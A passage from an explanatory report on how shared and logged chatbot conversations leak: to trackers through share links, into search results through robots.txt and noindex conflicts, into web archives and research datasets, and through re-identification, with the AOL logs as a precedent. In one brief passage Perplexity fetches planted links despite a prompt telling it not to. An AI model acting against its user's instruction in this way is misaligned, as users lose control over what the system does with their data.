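- Scripts from advertising and analytics companies can read the address of any page that includes them, and report it.

Some of these leaks have simple fixes. Mozilla's security guidelines recommend setting a Referrer Policy, which stops the browser from giving the full address to the next site. Most current browsers now shorten the address even without this setting. The service can also show only the words "Shared conversation" in previews, but it cannot control the recipient's add-ons or phishing checks.

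In a 2014 post quoted by the blogger Patrick Durusau, the W3C's architecture group described a recent case in which document-sharing services had exposed confidential files because the private links to them had leaked.

An early W3C draft advised developers not to use capability URLs by default, because they are secure only in "tightly controlled circumstances". Tennison's later version is milder and holds that they are often secure enough with the recommended safeguards. The stricter advice suits chatbot conversations better, because a leaked conversation can do more harm than a leaked link to a meeting poll, which reveals when people are free and which the organiser can replace.

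### The LeakyLM disclosure

In May 2026, researchers at IMDEA Networks in Madrid published LeakyLM, a disclosure about ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the AI search service Perplexity. They examined both whether other people could open a conversation's permalink and which outside companies received that link.

| Service | Guest without an account | User with an account |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Only the owner can open the permalink, unless they share the chat | Same |
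| Claude | No guest use | Only the owner, unless they share the chat |
| Perplexity | Anyone with the permalink | Only the owner, unless they share it with named people or everyone |
| Grok | Anyone with the permalink, always | Anyone with the permalink, unless the user restricts it |

LeakyLM also lists paid ChatGPT and Claude accounts as having access controls for sharing. OpenAI doesn't let users of personal accounts specify recipients, so for ChatGPT this probably refers to workspace plans.

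Grok's default is the most worrying because it applies before anyone presses "Share". A guest who asked Grok about a miscarriage got a page that anyone with the address could read, and had no setting to restrict access. Guest use does not require this. ChatGPT also lets guests chat but keeps their conversations closed to others, which a service can do by recognising the browser that started the chat. Grok users with accounts could restrict access, but links they had already shared stayed open until they revoked them one chat at a time.

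When a Perplexity user opened a chat to everyone, the share link was the chat's existing permalink, so any company that had logged that address while the chat was private could then open the chat. A service can avoid this by creating a new address for the shared copy, as ChatGPT and Claude do.

Both Grok and Perplexity sent conversation addresses to Meta through the Meta Pixel, a tracking script that many websites use to measure their advertising. Grok's shared pages also exposed conversation content through Open Graph data, hidden labels that other sites use to build a preview. These labels linked to a screenshot of the conversation and contained the exact text of a message. TikTok's tracker read the labels and sent them to TikTok, but only after someone had accepted non-essential cookies. Anyone with the share link could also work out the screenshot's address and open it without signing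 in. According to Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, Google and Meta also received the screenshot and the latest prompt.

### Whether this was a leak

The researchers concede that they "do not yet have evidence that conversations are read by trackers", but they claim that the companies receiving the addresses could have read the conversations.

ndurner, in a blog post also called *LeakyLM*, objected that the disclosure was more dramatic than its best evidence. Only on Grok, and in some Perplexity set-ups, could an address have given a tracker the conversation itself. What ChatGPT and Claude sent was narrower, such as addresses that would not open, chat titles and email addresses. ndurner considers this a privacy concern, but not a leak of conversations in the ordinary sense.

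The criticism of the framing is fair, and the researchers hardly dispute the substance. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) also singles out Grok and Perplexity for sending trackers links with weak access control. But ndurner's distinction between a conversation and its title matters less when the title is revealing. ChatGPT sent the titles of free users' chats to Google Analytics even if the users had rejected cookies, and a title such as "Miscarriage and sick leave" would give Google most of what the woman wanted to keep from her employer.

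To check whether anybody was reading the chats, the team later planted test links in Grok conversations. Over the following hours and days, the links received 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries (Cornelißen, 2026, *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*). Whoever or whatever followed the links must have had access to the text, but the visits do not show who or what it was, and it may have been xAI's own software. Perplexity repeatedly fetched the links planted in its chats, even when the prompt told it not to. Zahn reported in October that the researchers still had no evidence of recipients reading conversations.

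### Trackers on other chatbots

*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem more widely, across 20 chatbots. The researchers opened a new account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me", and recorded what the browser sent. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, the chat's title, address and identifier, and the test user's name and email, including scrambled forms of each.

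Fifteen of the 20 sent the chat's address or identifier to outside companies, reaching 29 destinations in all. The 15 appear to include Gemini, which sent its data only to Google's own services, so a strict count would be 14. Most of this sharing was probably unplanned. Standard tags from Meta, Google and Microsoft report the address of the page they are on, and on a chatbot that address identifies one person's conversation.

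The risk of a tracker receiving a chat's address depends on whether anyone with the address can open the chat. If they can't, the tracking company can tell that the same user came back to the same conversation, but it gets an error or a sign-in page if it tries to read it. If they can, the tracking company can read the conversation, and so can anyone who later gets into its logs, such as an employee or a thief. Jazlan and colleagues did not report which of the addresses opened, so their results don't show that conversations were readable on all 15 chatbots.

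Restricting who can open a page does not stop a script on that page from reading the conversation. Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the prompt and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what users see so that companies can replay their visits. The script was already running on the signed-in user's page, so it did not have to pass an access check.

The studies disagree on some details. Jazlan and colleagues found no identity or conversation data going to third parties from the seven chatbots' private modes, but LeakyLM warned that such modes made no difference. Jazlan and colleagues also found no chat address leaving Perplexity, while LeakyLM found one going to Datadog, a monitoring company. Jazlan and colleagues ran one short session per mode, so they may have missed some data flows, and companies often change their trackers.

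IMDEA's full paper, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), extends LeakyLM to nine services. The team ran the tests in Spain in May 2026 with health-related prompts and analysed each combination of settings once, according to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026). Six of the nine websites sent outside companies something taken from the conversation, such as its address or title. Shared chats opened without a login on all nine websites, and Cornelißen reports that nine outside companies had trackers on the share pages and could see the whole conversation.

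*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) tested 42 platforms in May 2026, including health and legal chatbots. It found that 21 sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent users' exact prompts. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers concerned during the study.

### What the companies have changed

Perplexity stopped sending data to the Meta Pixel on 3 April 2026, probably because users had filed a class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google three days earlier. LeakyLM didn't appear until a month later. OpenAI added a passage about third-party trackers to its privacy policy in August, and the researchers leave open whether their work influenced the change. Anthropic has since made named recipients the default for sharing Claude chats.

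xAI has changed less. The researchers notified it on 17 April and had received no reply by September. Grok's conversation links were still public when they checked on 10 September, according to Cornelißen, who also describes Perplexity's guest chats as public. Removing a tracker takes away one route by which an address gets out, but people can still forward the link, and it will still open.

### What each control costs

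| Control | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipients who sign in | A leaked address opens for nobody else | Recipients need an account, and the owner must know which email address they use |
| Sign-in for a whole organisation | Keeps outsiders out | Any colleague with the link can read the chat, including the owner's manager |
| Expiry date | Closes links that people have forgotten | Breaks links in forum answers and documents |
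| Access log | Shows the owner that somebody has opened the link | Records what recipients read |
| Revocation | Closes a link after a leak | Cuts off everyone who uses that link, and comes too late for anyone who has copied the text |
| No trackers on share pages | Keeps the address and text from outside companies | The company loses some advertising and usage data |

A service can let named recipients read a shared chat without an account by emailing each of them a one-time code to type in. This is slower than clicking a link, and it fails if the owner enters an old email address.

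Expiry matters most for people who share often. Someone who shares one chat a week through permanent links will have 104 open conversations after two years. If the links expire after 30 days, that person will have only four or five open at any time. But an expiry date does not stop a crawler from reaching a conversation before the link expires.

Access logs are of limited use when the link is open. The early W3C draft points out that legitimate visits can be told from illegitimate ones only by clues such as the visitor's internet address and browser type. Preview tools and security scanners would also appear in the log, so an owner who had sent the link to one person might see six visits and panic. With a restricted link, the log can identify each reader, but the sister may not want the woman to know that she opened the chat at 3 a.m. and never replied. A count of readers would usually be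 enough.

Revocation works better if each recipient has a separate link, as Tennison suggests. The owner can then revoke a leaked link without cutting off everyone else, and can tell whose it was. For a chat sent to two or three people, though, restricting access to those people by name is hardly more work and gives better protection.

Users lose nothing when a company removes trackers from share pages. The company can count visits on its own servers. If it uses an outside analytics tool, it can remove the chat's identifier from the address before the tool reports it, as Jazlan and colleagues recommend. It should apply the same rule to restricted pages, because a tracker there runs in the browser of someone who has already passed the access check.

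### Defaults for different uses

A chat that nobody has shared should stay closed to others, whether or not the user has an account. Naming the recipients is still the best default for sharing a personal conversation, and recipients without an account can use the emailed code. If the owner chooses an open link instead, it should expire after a week or so unless they extend it. A week gives the woman's sister enough time to comment on an email, and if the link expires first, the woman can send a new one.

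At work, shared links should again open only for named colleagues by default. "Anyone at the company" suits a guide to the expenses system, but under that setting the woman's manager could open her complaint about him if a colleague passed him the link. When an employee leaves, links that depend on their work account should stop working for them.

An open link to a programming answer, recipe or teaching example should not expire, because a dead link in a forum answer is useless to the next person with the same bug.

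## Keeping shared conversations out of search engines and archives

Someone who sends an open link to a relative probably doesn't want Google to list it, though a programmer who posts one in a forum may. A company can ask search engines in two ways to leave shared chats out of their results, but if it uses both at once, the chats may still appear.

### How a search engine finds and lists a page

Search engines don't automatically find a page when somebody creates it. Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* describes the two usual ways they find one. The site's owner can submit the page's address, for example in a sitemap (a file that lists the site's pages), or the search engine can find a link to it on a page it has already indexed, such as a forum thread.

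The search engine then crawls the page and decides whether to index it. Site owners have a separate instruction for each step:

- **robots.txt** is a single file for the whole site. It lists the paths that crawlers should not fetch, and a crawler checks it before opening a page.
- **noindex** comes with the page itself, either as a tag in the page's code or in a header, a line the server sends ahead of the page. A crawler has to request the page to receive it.

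Suppose a company blocks crawlers from its shared conversations with robots.txt and also puts a noindex tag on those pages. A crawler finds a share link in a forum, checks robots.txt and doesn't open the page, so it never reads the noindex tag. But the search engine now has the address from the forum and may list it in its results.

| Does robots.txt block the page? | Does the page have a noindex? | What Google may do if another site links to the page |
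|---|---|---|
| No | No | Read the page and list it, with text from the conversation |
| No | Yes | Read the instruction and leave the page out |
| Yes | No | List the address without reading the page |
| Yes | Yes | List the address without reading the page or its noindex |

Robots.txt applies only to crawlers, so a person who clicks on a bare address in the search results gets the whole conversation. Blocking crawlers does limit how people can find the conversation, because Google can't match a search to text it hasn't crawled. If a woman's name appears only inside a chat, her employer won't find the chat by searching for her name. But anyone can search Google for every address it has indexed that begins with "claude.ai/share" and open the results one by one.

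Google's staff have explained the difference between disallow and noindex for years. According to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, Google's John Mueller recommends noindex for keeping a page out of search results, and his colleague Martin Splitt advises against using both instructions on the same page. According to WIRED, Bing tells developers in its documentation to add a noindex tag as well if they block its crawler. Following that advice could leave a page with the combination Splitt advises against.

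A company may still have good reasons to block crawlers with robots.txt. Google's crawler has to request a page to read its noindex, and it would normally receive the conversation too. The company can avoid this by sending search crawlers the noindex with an empty page. It may also want to keep out crawlers that collect training data for AI models. WIRED found that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all use robots.txt to keep competitors' crawlers off their chatbots' sites. The file can set different rules for different crawlers, so a company can let search engines reach the share pages and block the others.

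Both instructions are requests, and a crawler can ignore them. Only a sign-in check keeps out a crawler that does.

### Bard in 2023 and Grok in 2025

In the first of these cases, in September 2023, conversations that people had shared from Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, turned up in Google's search results. Bard's sharing option read "Let anyone with the link see what you've selected". Google had written the guidance on noindex, but Willison (2023) explains in *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results* that Bard's share pages weren't setting it correctly, and calls this a mistake rather than a deliberate decision. Google then blocked the pages from its index.

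The Grok case in August 2025 was much larger. Nolan (2025) reports in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations. They included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. One chat gave detailed instructions for assassinating Elon Musk, who owns xAI. Weeks earlier, Musk had used the ChatGPT listings to promote Grok as an alternative.

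Grok's share button, unlike ChatGPT's checkbox, came with no warning. Pressing it put the conversation on a page of Grok's website that search engines could list. Some people may have pressed it only to email themselves a copy.

Nolan cites a Forbes report that some marketers were discussing how to script Grok chats that mentioned their products, then share them to raise those products in Google's results. It is unclear whether this would work, since Google might treat such pages as spam. Still, even a company that cares little about privacy has a reason to use noindex, because its share pages could otherwise fill up with advertising.

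### Claude in September 2025

A month later, Forbes reported that Google and Bing had indexed Claude conversations too. Tech2 put the number at roughly 600. Anthropic said the conversations were indexed only because users had posted the links online. It also said that it gave search engines no sitemap of shared chats and blocked them from crawling its site.

The user who told Forbes they had never posted their chat had been discussing work, and asked for anonymity because of their job. Their account and Anthropic's could both be true if a colleague posted the link or software passed it on. The user might also have forgotten posting it, or not wanted to admit it. One anonymous person's account is weak evidence about the other 600 or so chats.

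Anthropic's explanation is also incomplete. If the company submitted no sitemap, search engines most likely found the links on other pages, but this doesn't show who posted them, and Anthropic's statement named no site where they had appeared. Anthropic could have investigated with Google's Search Console, a free service for site owners that can sometimes show which page led Google to an address.

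The dispute matters less than it may seem for deciding who should have prevented the listings. A noindex rule that Google could read would have kept a chat out of Google's results, whether the author, a colleague or a piece of software had spread the link. Anthropic relied on blocking crawlers, which cannot keep a link out of the results.

### Claude again in July 2026

On the weekend of 25–26 July 2026, Reddit users found that a Google search limited to Claude's share URLs returned a long list of chats. The following Monday, 404 Media brought the story to the press in *Tons of Peoples’ Claude Chats and Creations are Exposed on Google*.

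One person had asked which political party to join, and another had asked whether lawyers in Kansas must report their own ethics violations. TechCrunch found medical material, internal company documents, and files with the names and phone numbers of primary-school children. *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (Schneier, 2026) lists meeting notes, what looked like a home-made therapy app, and a dashboard apparently built to analyse medical bills.

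Nobody has a reliable count of the shared conversations that search engines listed. Mishcon de Reya cites a report of more than 200 across at least 25 pages of search results. The Decoder's *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* reported that Reddit users had found thousands. Google, Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo all listed some of the chats.

Anthropic repeated most of its earlier defence. It still gave search engines no sitemaps, and it said that people make a conversation publicly accessible when they share it. Schneier, a security expert, summed up Anthropic's position as "it's not their problem". This time, the company's statement to reporters did not mention blocking crawlers, although the block was still in place. Anthropic also told TechCrunch that search engines would not index links sent in private messages, which is true only if every recipient keeps the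 link private.

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that search engines do not control which pages are public, and that Google gives site owners clear controls over crawling and indexing. "We always respect those directives," he told WIRED. Google had given MediaPost much the same answer in 2025. The defence is fair, because Anthropic, not Google, could change the instructions on Claude's pages. But Google could respect those instructions, as it defines them, and still list an address that Anthropic had told it not to fetch.

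### What the checks of Claude's pages showed

Many outlets blamed a missing noindex tag. The Decoder reported that the feature "apparently lacked a noindex tag", and WIRED found none on a sample of the exposed pages. Some developers argued that Anthropic should block indexing by default.

Later checks complicated this explanation. On 26 July, the IT consultant Daniel J. Glover reported that Claude's share pages had conflicting rules. Search Engine Journal tested them the next day and found the same conflict:

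- Claude's robots.txt told all crawlers to stay away from share pages and made no exception for Google's.
- A live share page came with a header set to "none", which Google treats as including noindex.
- The server sent the same header when the request claimed to come from Google's crawler.

Claude's share pages therefore fell in the last row of the table. Anthropic had put an instruction on the pages telling Google not to list them, but it had also told Google not to crawl those pages, so Google would not see the instruction.

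The findings of WIRED and Search Engine Journal may both be correct. A noindex header doesn't appear in a page's code, where a reporter would look for a noindex tag, so the pages could have had the header without the tag. Anthropic didn't answer WIRED's question about why the tag was missing.

Nobody outside Anthropic has established whether the company added the header months earlier or that weekend in response to the complaints. Search Engine Journal could not confirm either possibility, or find out what Google received when it first came across the addresses. WIRED found the block in a saved copy of Claude's robots.txt from September 2025, so it was in place by then.

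That block is enough to explain the listings. Google could list the addresses whether or not the pages had the header, because the block kept it from reading the header. Adding a noindex, as the developers suggested, would have made no difference at Google unless Anthropic also lifted the block. Old screenshots of the search results might help settle what happened. If they showed text from inside the chats, Google's crawler must have read the pages, and something other than the block went wrong.

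Artifacts had a separate path on Claude's site. Search Engine Journal found that robots.txt did not block this path, but did not check whether the artifacts had a noindex directive. The Decoder found many artifacts by adding a keyword to a search of Claude's site, which suggests that Google had indexed their text. If so, artifacts were easier to find than chats, because a stranger could search for them by subject.

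Artifacts also stayed in the search results longer than chats. On the Monday afternoon, Axios could no longer find chats on Google but could still find artifacts, including business plans and a document on how to run a clinical trial. Users have to remove artifacts separately, because unsharing a chat does not unpublish an artifact made in it.

### Why removal is incomplete

The share pages disappeared from Google's results within days, which TechSpot attributes to Anthropic's use of Google's controls for site owners. Bing was slower to drop them, and still showed "about 612 results" when WIRED ran the same search there after Google had stopped returning the chats.

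Even on Google, the chats could reappear in search results, because Google's removal tool for site owners hides a page for only about six months. For lasting removal, the crawler has to read a noindex rule or find that the page is gone, and a robots.txt block prevents it from doing either.

Users can do only part of this themselves. Claude users can close a shared link by unsharing the chat in their privacy settings, but they can't control what Anthropic sends to Google's crawler. If a closed link still appears in search results, they can ask Google to remove it through a public form for reporting pages that no longer exist, though all this is a lot to expect of someone who only wanted a friend's opinion.

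Closing a link also doesn't remove copies people have already made. Hiru News reported that many of the Claude chats had been saved and shared widely by the time the results disappeared.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, deliberately saves copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 chatbot conversations there. A noindex instruction doesn't prevent this because it applies to search results, not to saving pages.

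The Wayback Machine also weakens the main protection an open link has, which is a long random address that nobody can guess. The archive lets people look up saved addresses by their first few characters, so anyone who knows how a chatbot's share links begin can list the ones it has saved. The archived copy may still open after the owner deletes the link.

Archives should still save pages from AI companies' sites. WIRED could date Anthropic's robots.txt block only because the Wayback Machine had saved the file, and in the ChatGPT case, old copies of OpenAI's help page showed when the company began allowing indexing. A company can ask archives to skip its share pages while leaving its help pages open to them.

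### Research collections made from archived addresses

Researchers have used the archive's list of addresses to build datasets. For *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Wayback Machine for addresses that matched the share links of five services, then used an automated browser to open each page and copy the conversation. The resulting dataset contains 142,808 conversations in 95 languages, dating from April 2023 to October 2025.

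| Service | Conversations in ShareChat |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 |
| Perplexity | 17,305 |
| Grok | 14,415 |
| Gemini | 7,402 |
| Claude | 946 |

The collection probably overlaps heavily with the 130,000 chats that 404 Media described, since both came from the same archive. Yan and colleagues cannot tell how much the differences between chatbots reflect people's sharing habits and how much they reflect the way the data was gathered, so the small number for Claude doesn't show that its links were safer. The researchers are still adding newly shared conversations to the collection.

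A university ethics board approved the data collection, and the researchers did not bypass any sign-in. They used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, then checked the results with a language model and by hand. They also replaced user identifiers with scrambled codes. The dataset's licence allows only non-commercial research and forbids attempts to identify anyone.

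Such data is useful because most earlier collections came from people who knew researchers would read what they typed, so they may have behaved differently. Shared chats also show how people use the actual products, including which sources a chatbot cites and what follow-up questions people ask.

But the data is free of that bias because the users did not know that researchers would read it. People did share the links voluntarily, as Yan and colleagues stress, but someone who sends a chat to a friend has agreed only to show it to that friend. Under contextual integrity, adding the chat to a dataset changes both the recipient and the transmission principle (the terms on which it was shared), even if the page was open when the researchers visited it. Removing names protects people less when a chat contains a long personal story that acquaintances might recognise, and a licence will not stop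 someone who ignores it.

The scrambled codes could also expose people if they let readers of a published file group conversations by user. Details that are harmless in separate chats may identify someone when put together. ShareChat's 17,305 Perplexity conversations came from 4,763 users, an average of between three and four each.

For most research on how chatbots perform, these risks are probably acceptable if the safeguards work, because few such studies need personal stories. Researchers could reduce the risks further with little effort. Before each release, they could check that every share link still opens and remove any conversation whose owner has closed the link. They could also leave out long conversations about health or relationships unless a study needs them.

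### What to do when shared chats turn up in search results

Suppose a chatbot company learns on a Saturday that Google is listing its users' shared chats, and that 100,000 share links are live.

The company should first disable the pages, which immediately stops the links from working, whether people find them through Google, Bing, a forum or a saved list. Hiding only the search results, as in the Claude case, would leave the pages open to anyone who had copied the addresses. Disabling every link will annoy people who posted a programming answer on purpose, but they can turn their links back on with a click.

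Next, the company's engineers should add a noindex to every share page, check that it works, and only then lift the robots.txt block for search engines so their crawlers can read the noindex. If they lift the block first, crawlers may read and list any chats that are open again, this time with their text. Lifting the block also lets crawlers discover that the disabled pages are gone.

The engineers should then test the pages from outside the company, as Search Engine Journal did. They can request a share page as an ordinary visitor and then as a search crawler, checking both the header and the code for noindex. They should repeat the test for every path that holds users' material, including documents, apps and preview images.

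The company should also send removal requests to each search engine without waiting for crawlers to revisit the pages. Google and Bing each have a tool for this. DuckDuckGo takes most of its ordinary results from Bing, so removal from Bing should carry over, but Brave has its own index and needs a separate request. The company should ask the Internet Archive to take down its copies and send a list of the closed links to the makers of any known research collection.

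The company needs to tell users what happened, and it can contact them because it knows which account created each link. A useful message would identify the chat, state where it appeared and for how long, and warn that copies may exist. A vague notice such as "Some shared content may have been visible in search" would leave users guessing which of their chats were exposed.

On the first day, the company should search the exposed chats for passwords, wallet keys, door codes and similar secrets, and contact the affected users without waiting for the other steps. Only the owner can change these secrets, and a thief may already have them. The company usually has no way to reach other people named in a chat, such as the schoolchildren in the Claude files, so its message should ask the user to tell them or their parents.

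Finally, the company has to measure how many share links are still listed. Searching for each link in a random sample is better than relying on the number at the top of a results page, which is only the search engine's estimate. If Bing lists 12 links out of a sample of 1,000, it probably lists about 1,200 of all 100,000 links, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 700 to 2,100. The company should do the same for other search engines and the Wayback Machine, and repeat the checks for several months in case listings return. Its server logs may also show how many visitors arrived from search results, which is the closest it can get to counting the strangers who opened the chats.

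A test that takes much less work can catch the problem before any user does. An engineer shares a harmless chat, posts the link on a few public pages that search engines crawl, and searches for the chat every week. If Anthropic had done this after September 2025, it might well have found the conflict in its rules before Reddit users did.

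## Releasing conversation logs to researchers, courts and the public

A company's logs also hold conversations that users never shared. Strangers may read these conversations if the company releases them or a court orders it to hand them over. In either case, the usual safeguard is to remove the names first, as AOL did in 2006.

### The AOL search logs

At the end of July 2006, AOL put three months of its users' searches on a public website. The file's description, AOL's *500k User Session Collection*, reports 21,011,340 new searches by 657,426 users between 1 March and 31 May, an average of 32 each. Every line gave a user number, the search, the time and, if the user had clicked on a result, the result's rank and website. AOL had replaced account names with these numbers but had not filtered what people typed.

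The release had a respectable purpose, because academics who want to improve search engines need real searches. The description suggests studying personalisation and how people reword searches. It also includes a request to cite *A picture of search* (Pass, Chowdhury and Torgeson, 2006), a survey of ways to measure how well a large search service works. Two of its three authors worked at AOL. Some of these measures concern a user's whole session, so researchers needed the user numbers to tell which searches came from the same person.

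Bloggers soon found the file, and AOL took it down over the first weekend of August. *AOL Takes Down Site With Users' Search Data* (Nakashima, 2006) reports that a technician had posted it without consulting the company's privacy department. AOL called the release "a screw-up" but maintained that nothing in it linked the accounts to identifiable people. Michael Arrington, the editor of TechCrunch, had already found names, addresses, and credit card and Social Security numbers among the searches.

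New York Times reporters Barbaro and Zeller (2006) then identified user 4417749, as they describe in *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in one housing development in the same county. The reporters traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. She recognised them when a reporter read some to her, and said, "My goodness, it's my whole personal life."

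Once the reporters knew who she was, they could use the number to find all her other searches, including ones about numb fingers, single men of 60 and a dog that urinated on everything. Fourmilab's *Zipf's Law and the AOL Query Database* (2006) had described this danger the day before, calling the numbers a "thread" that connects all of a person's searches to any one that identifies them.

A reader could also have drawn false conclusions about Arnold. She had searched for "hand tremors", "bipolar" and the effects of nicotine on behalf of worried friends. An insurer with the same list might have concluded that she was ill, and she would have had no chance to correct it. The file could also expose friends because, as AOL's spokesman rightly said in arguing that searches identify people poorly, someone may type a friend's name.

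Taking the file down achieved little because copies kept circulating and programmers built websites for searching them. *Popular Queries* (2012) used logs downloaded six years later to study caching, in which a search engine stores answers to common searches for reuse. CNNMoney's *AOL, Part 2* reported that AOL's chief technology officer resigned, and World Privacy Forum's *AOL Releases The Unfiltered Search Histories Of 657,000-Plus Users* announced a privacy group's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. AOL apologised to Arnold, who planned to cancel her subscription.

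Researchers studying caching probably didn't need the user ID numbers. They mainly need to know how often people make each search, and AOL could have published that as a table of common searches without exposing anyone's three-month search history.

### How three ordinary facts identify someone

Suppose a vet uses a chatbot for a year. In March she asks about parking near her home and names her town, in June she asks how to handle an angry pet owner, and in September she asks for recipes because she has coeliac disease, which affects about one person in 100. The company then publishes her conversations under a number instead of her name.

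| What a reader has learned | People who fit |
|---|---|
| She lives in a country of 60 million | 60,000,000 |
| Her town has 20,000 people | 20,000 |
| She is one of the town's ten vets | 10 |
| She has coeliac disease | Probably 1 |

Each of the other nine vets has a 1% chance of having the disease, so the chance that none of them has it is about 91% (0.99⁹). None of the three facts is unusual, and software that searches for names and phone numbers would leave at least two of them in.

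A stranger could find the ten names on local practices' websites but might not know which vet avoids gluten. The vet's receptionist knows, and could then read whatever else the vet told the chatbot that year.

If the company gave every conversation a separate number, the September chat alone could have come from any of about 600,000 people, and the June chat from any vet in the country. This protection is strong and easy to apply, but it prevents research on how a person's use changes over time. It also fails when one long conversation contains all three facts.

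### What a model infers from the rest

Companies could try to remove revealing facts as well as names. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a language model can still infer about people after software has removed what they say about themselves. They used ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and checked the model's inferences against survey answers.

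A model classified 34.5% of the 1,242,109 user messages in the histories as disclosing something personal, most often about work, education or habits. This share may be too high, because the researchers instructed the model, when sorting disclosures, to assume that people's questions are about themselves. Under that assumption, Thelma Arnold's searches about tremors would have counted as personal disclosures.

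The researchers then removed every message that the model, Meta's Llama 3.3, flagged as stating the sender's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. This left 1,057 people with more than ten messages each. They used the same model to predict three traits from the remaining messages. The table gives its F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the model misses members of a group or wrongly adds people to it. The percentages are derived from the study's results for each group.

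| Trait | F1 score | Guessed correctly | Correct if the model always named the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | About 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 0.76 | About 76% | 66% |
| Age, in four brackets | 0.51 | About 52% | 40% |

For country and gender, the model typically settled on the right answer within the first 5% of a person's messages, the smallest amount tested.

Its mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign of a young, male or Western user, so it recognised only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It also placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. An advertiser or employer who relied on such guesses would misjudge some people, as well as exposing personal details about others.

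The result for country is less impressive than it looks, because Brazilians were identifiable from their Portuguese, which no redaction tool would remove. Place names may also have helped. The paper's introduction describes removing them, but its methods section describes software that only counted them. If they stayed in, the model had an easier task than it would with properly redacted logs.

The model also didn't identify anyone, since millions of people are Indian men under 25. But such guesses can supply the details for the first steps in the vet's table when the text doesn't state them, and revealing a trait such as religion can be dangerous even without a name.

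For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and lists of videos watched. Guesses based on ChatGPT histories were the most accurate for age, education and vote, while those based on searches were better for gender, religion and income. The videos were the weakest source for five of the six traits. At least for these traits, chatbot logs therefore seem about as revealing as search histories, which counts against Christakis's view that the two differ in kind.

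### Five ways to release conversation data

The case for release is strong despite all this. If a chatbot encourages delusions or gives dangerous medical advice, its maker can count how often this happens but may not want to publish the number. Outsiders can test the chatbot with invented users, but these tests don't measure how many real people get such replies. Companies can release data for this kind of research in several ways.

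**Consent at collection.** The WildChat dataset contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to have them collected and published in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Users who read the terms should expect to find their words in the dataset, but the people they wrote about never agreed to this. Each conversation also comes with a scrambled IP address, which can link several chats much as the numbers AOL assigned to users linked their searches.

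**Redaction.** Software removes identifying details, as it did for ShareChat, but a life story can still give someone away.

**Summaries made by a model.** Anthropic's Clio has Claude summarise each conversation without private details. Software groups similar summaries, and Claude describes each group. The system drops groups that are too small and checks the rest for anything identifying. An analyst might see that many people want help with sick leave, but not the woman's email to HR. The protection depends on the model following its instructions. OpenAI (2025) says in a court filing that it took a related precaution in its own study of how people use ChatGPT, removing identifying details from a million messages and letting nobody on the research team read them.

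**Differential privacy.** This is a mathematical guarantee about published results. Take two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. For any set of possible results S, a method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The publisher chooses ε. If it is 0.1, including someone's records can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11, so readers would learn almost the same thing if that person had never used the chatbot. The guarantee holds even against someone who already knows a lot, like the vet's receptionist.

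Publishers usually achieve this by adding random noise. At ε = 0.1, the standard method changes a count of users who asked about miscarriage by less than 30 about 95% of the time. That much noise leaves a count of 5,000 useful but makes a count of four meaningless. Each additional result weakens the guarantee, so ten such counts give a total ε of up to 1, which allows a factor of about 2.7.

Under supervised access, researchers apply with a question, sign an agreement not to identify anyone, and work inside a system from which they can't copy the data. Staff check the results before releasing them. Zaman and Garimella recommend this kind of controlled access, with repeated tests of what a model can infer. Researchers still read people's conversations, however. A chatbot company that decides who gets access can also turn away its critics, so a university or statistics agency would be a better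 gatekeeper.

| Method | What outsiders can study | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Consent at collection | Real requests and answers, word for word | What people type when they don't expect an audience |
| Redaction | Most questions about the quality of answers | Whether a chatbot treats people differently by name or town |
| Model-made summaries | Broad patterns of use | Rare harms, and checking the summaries against the conversations |
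| Differential privacy | How common something is among many users | Rare harms, and reading what anyone wrote |
| Supervised access | Nearly everything, including changes in one person over months | Quick checks by people without approval |

A company should use the least revealing method that can answer the question. Counts are enough to show how many people ask for medical advice. A study of whether a chatbot worsens users' depression needs whole conversation histories, which the company should provide through supervised access, with the users' consent.

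### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations

Courts can demand logs that a company would rather keep private. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI, and other publishers and authors have brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for their deletion (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang, 2025).

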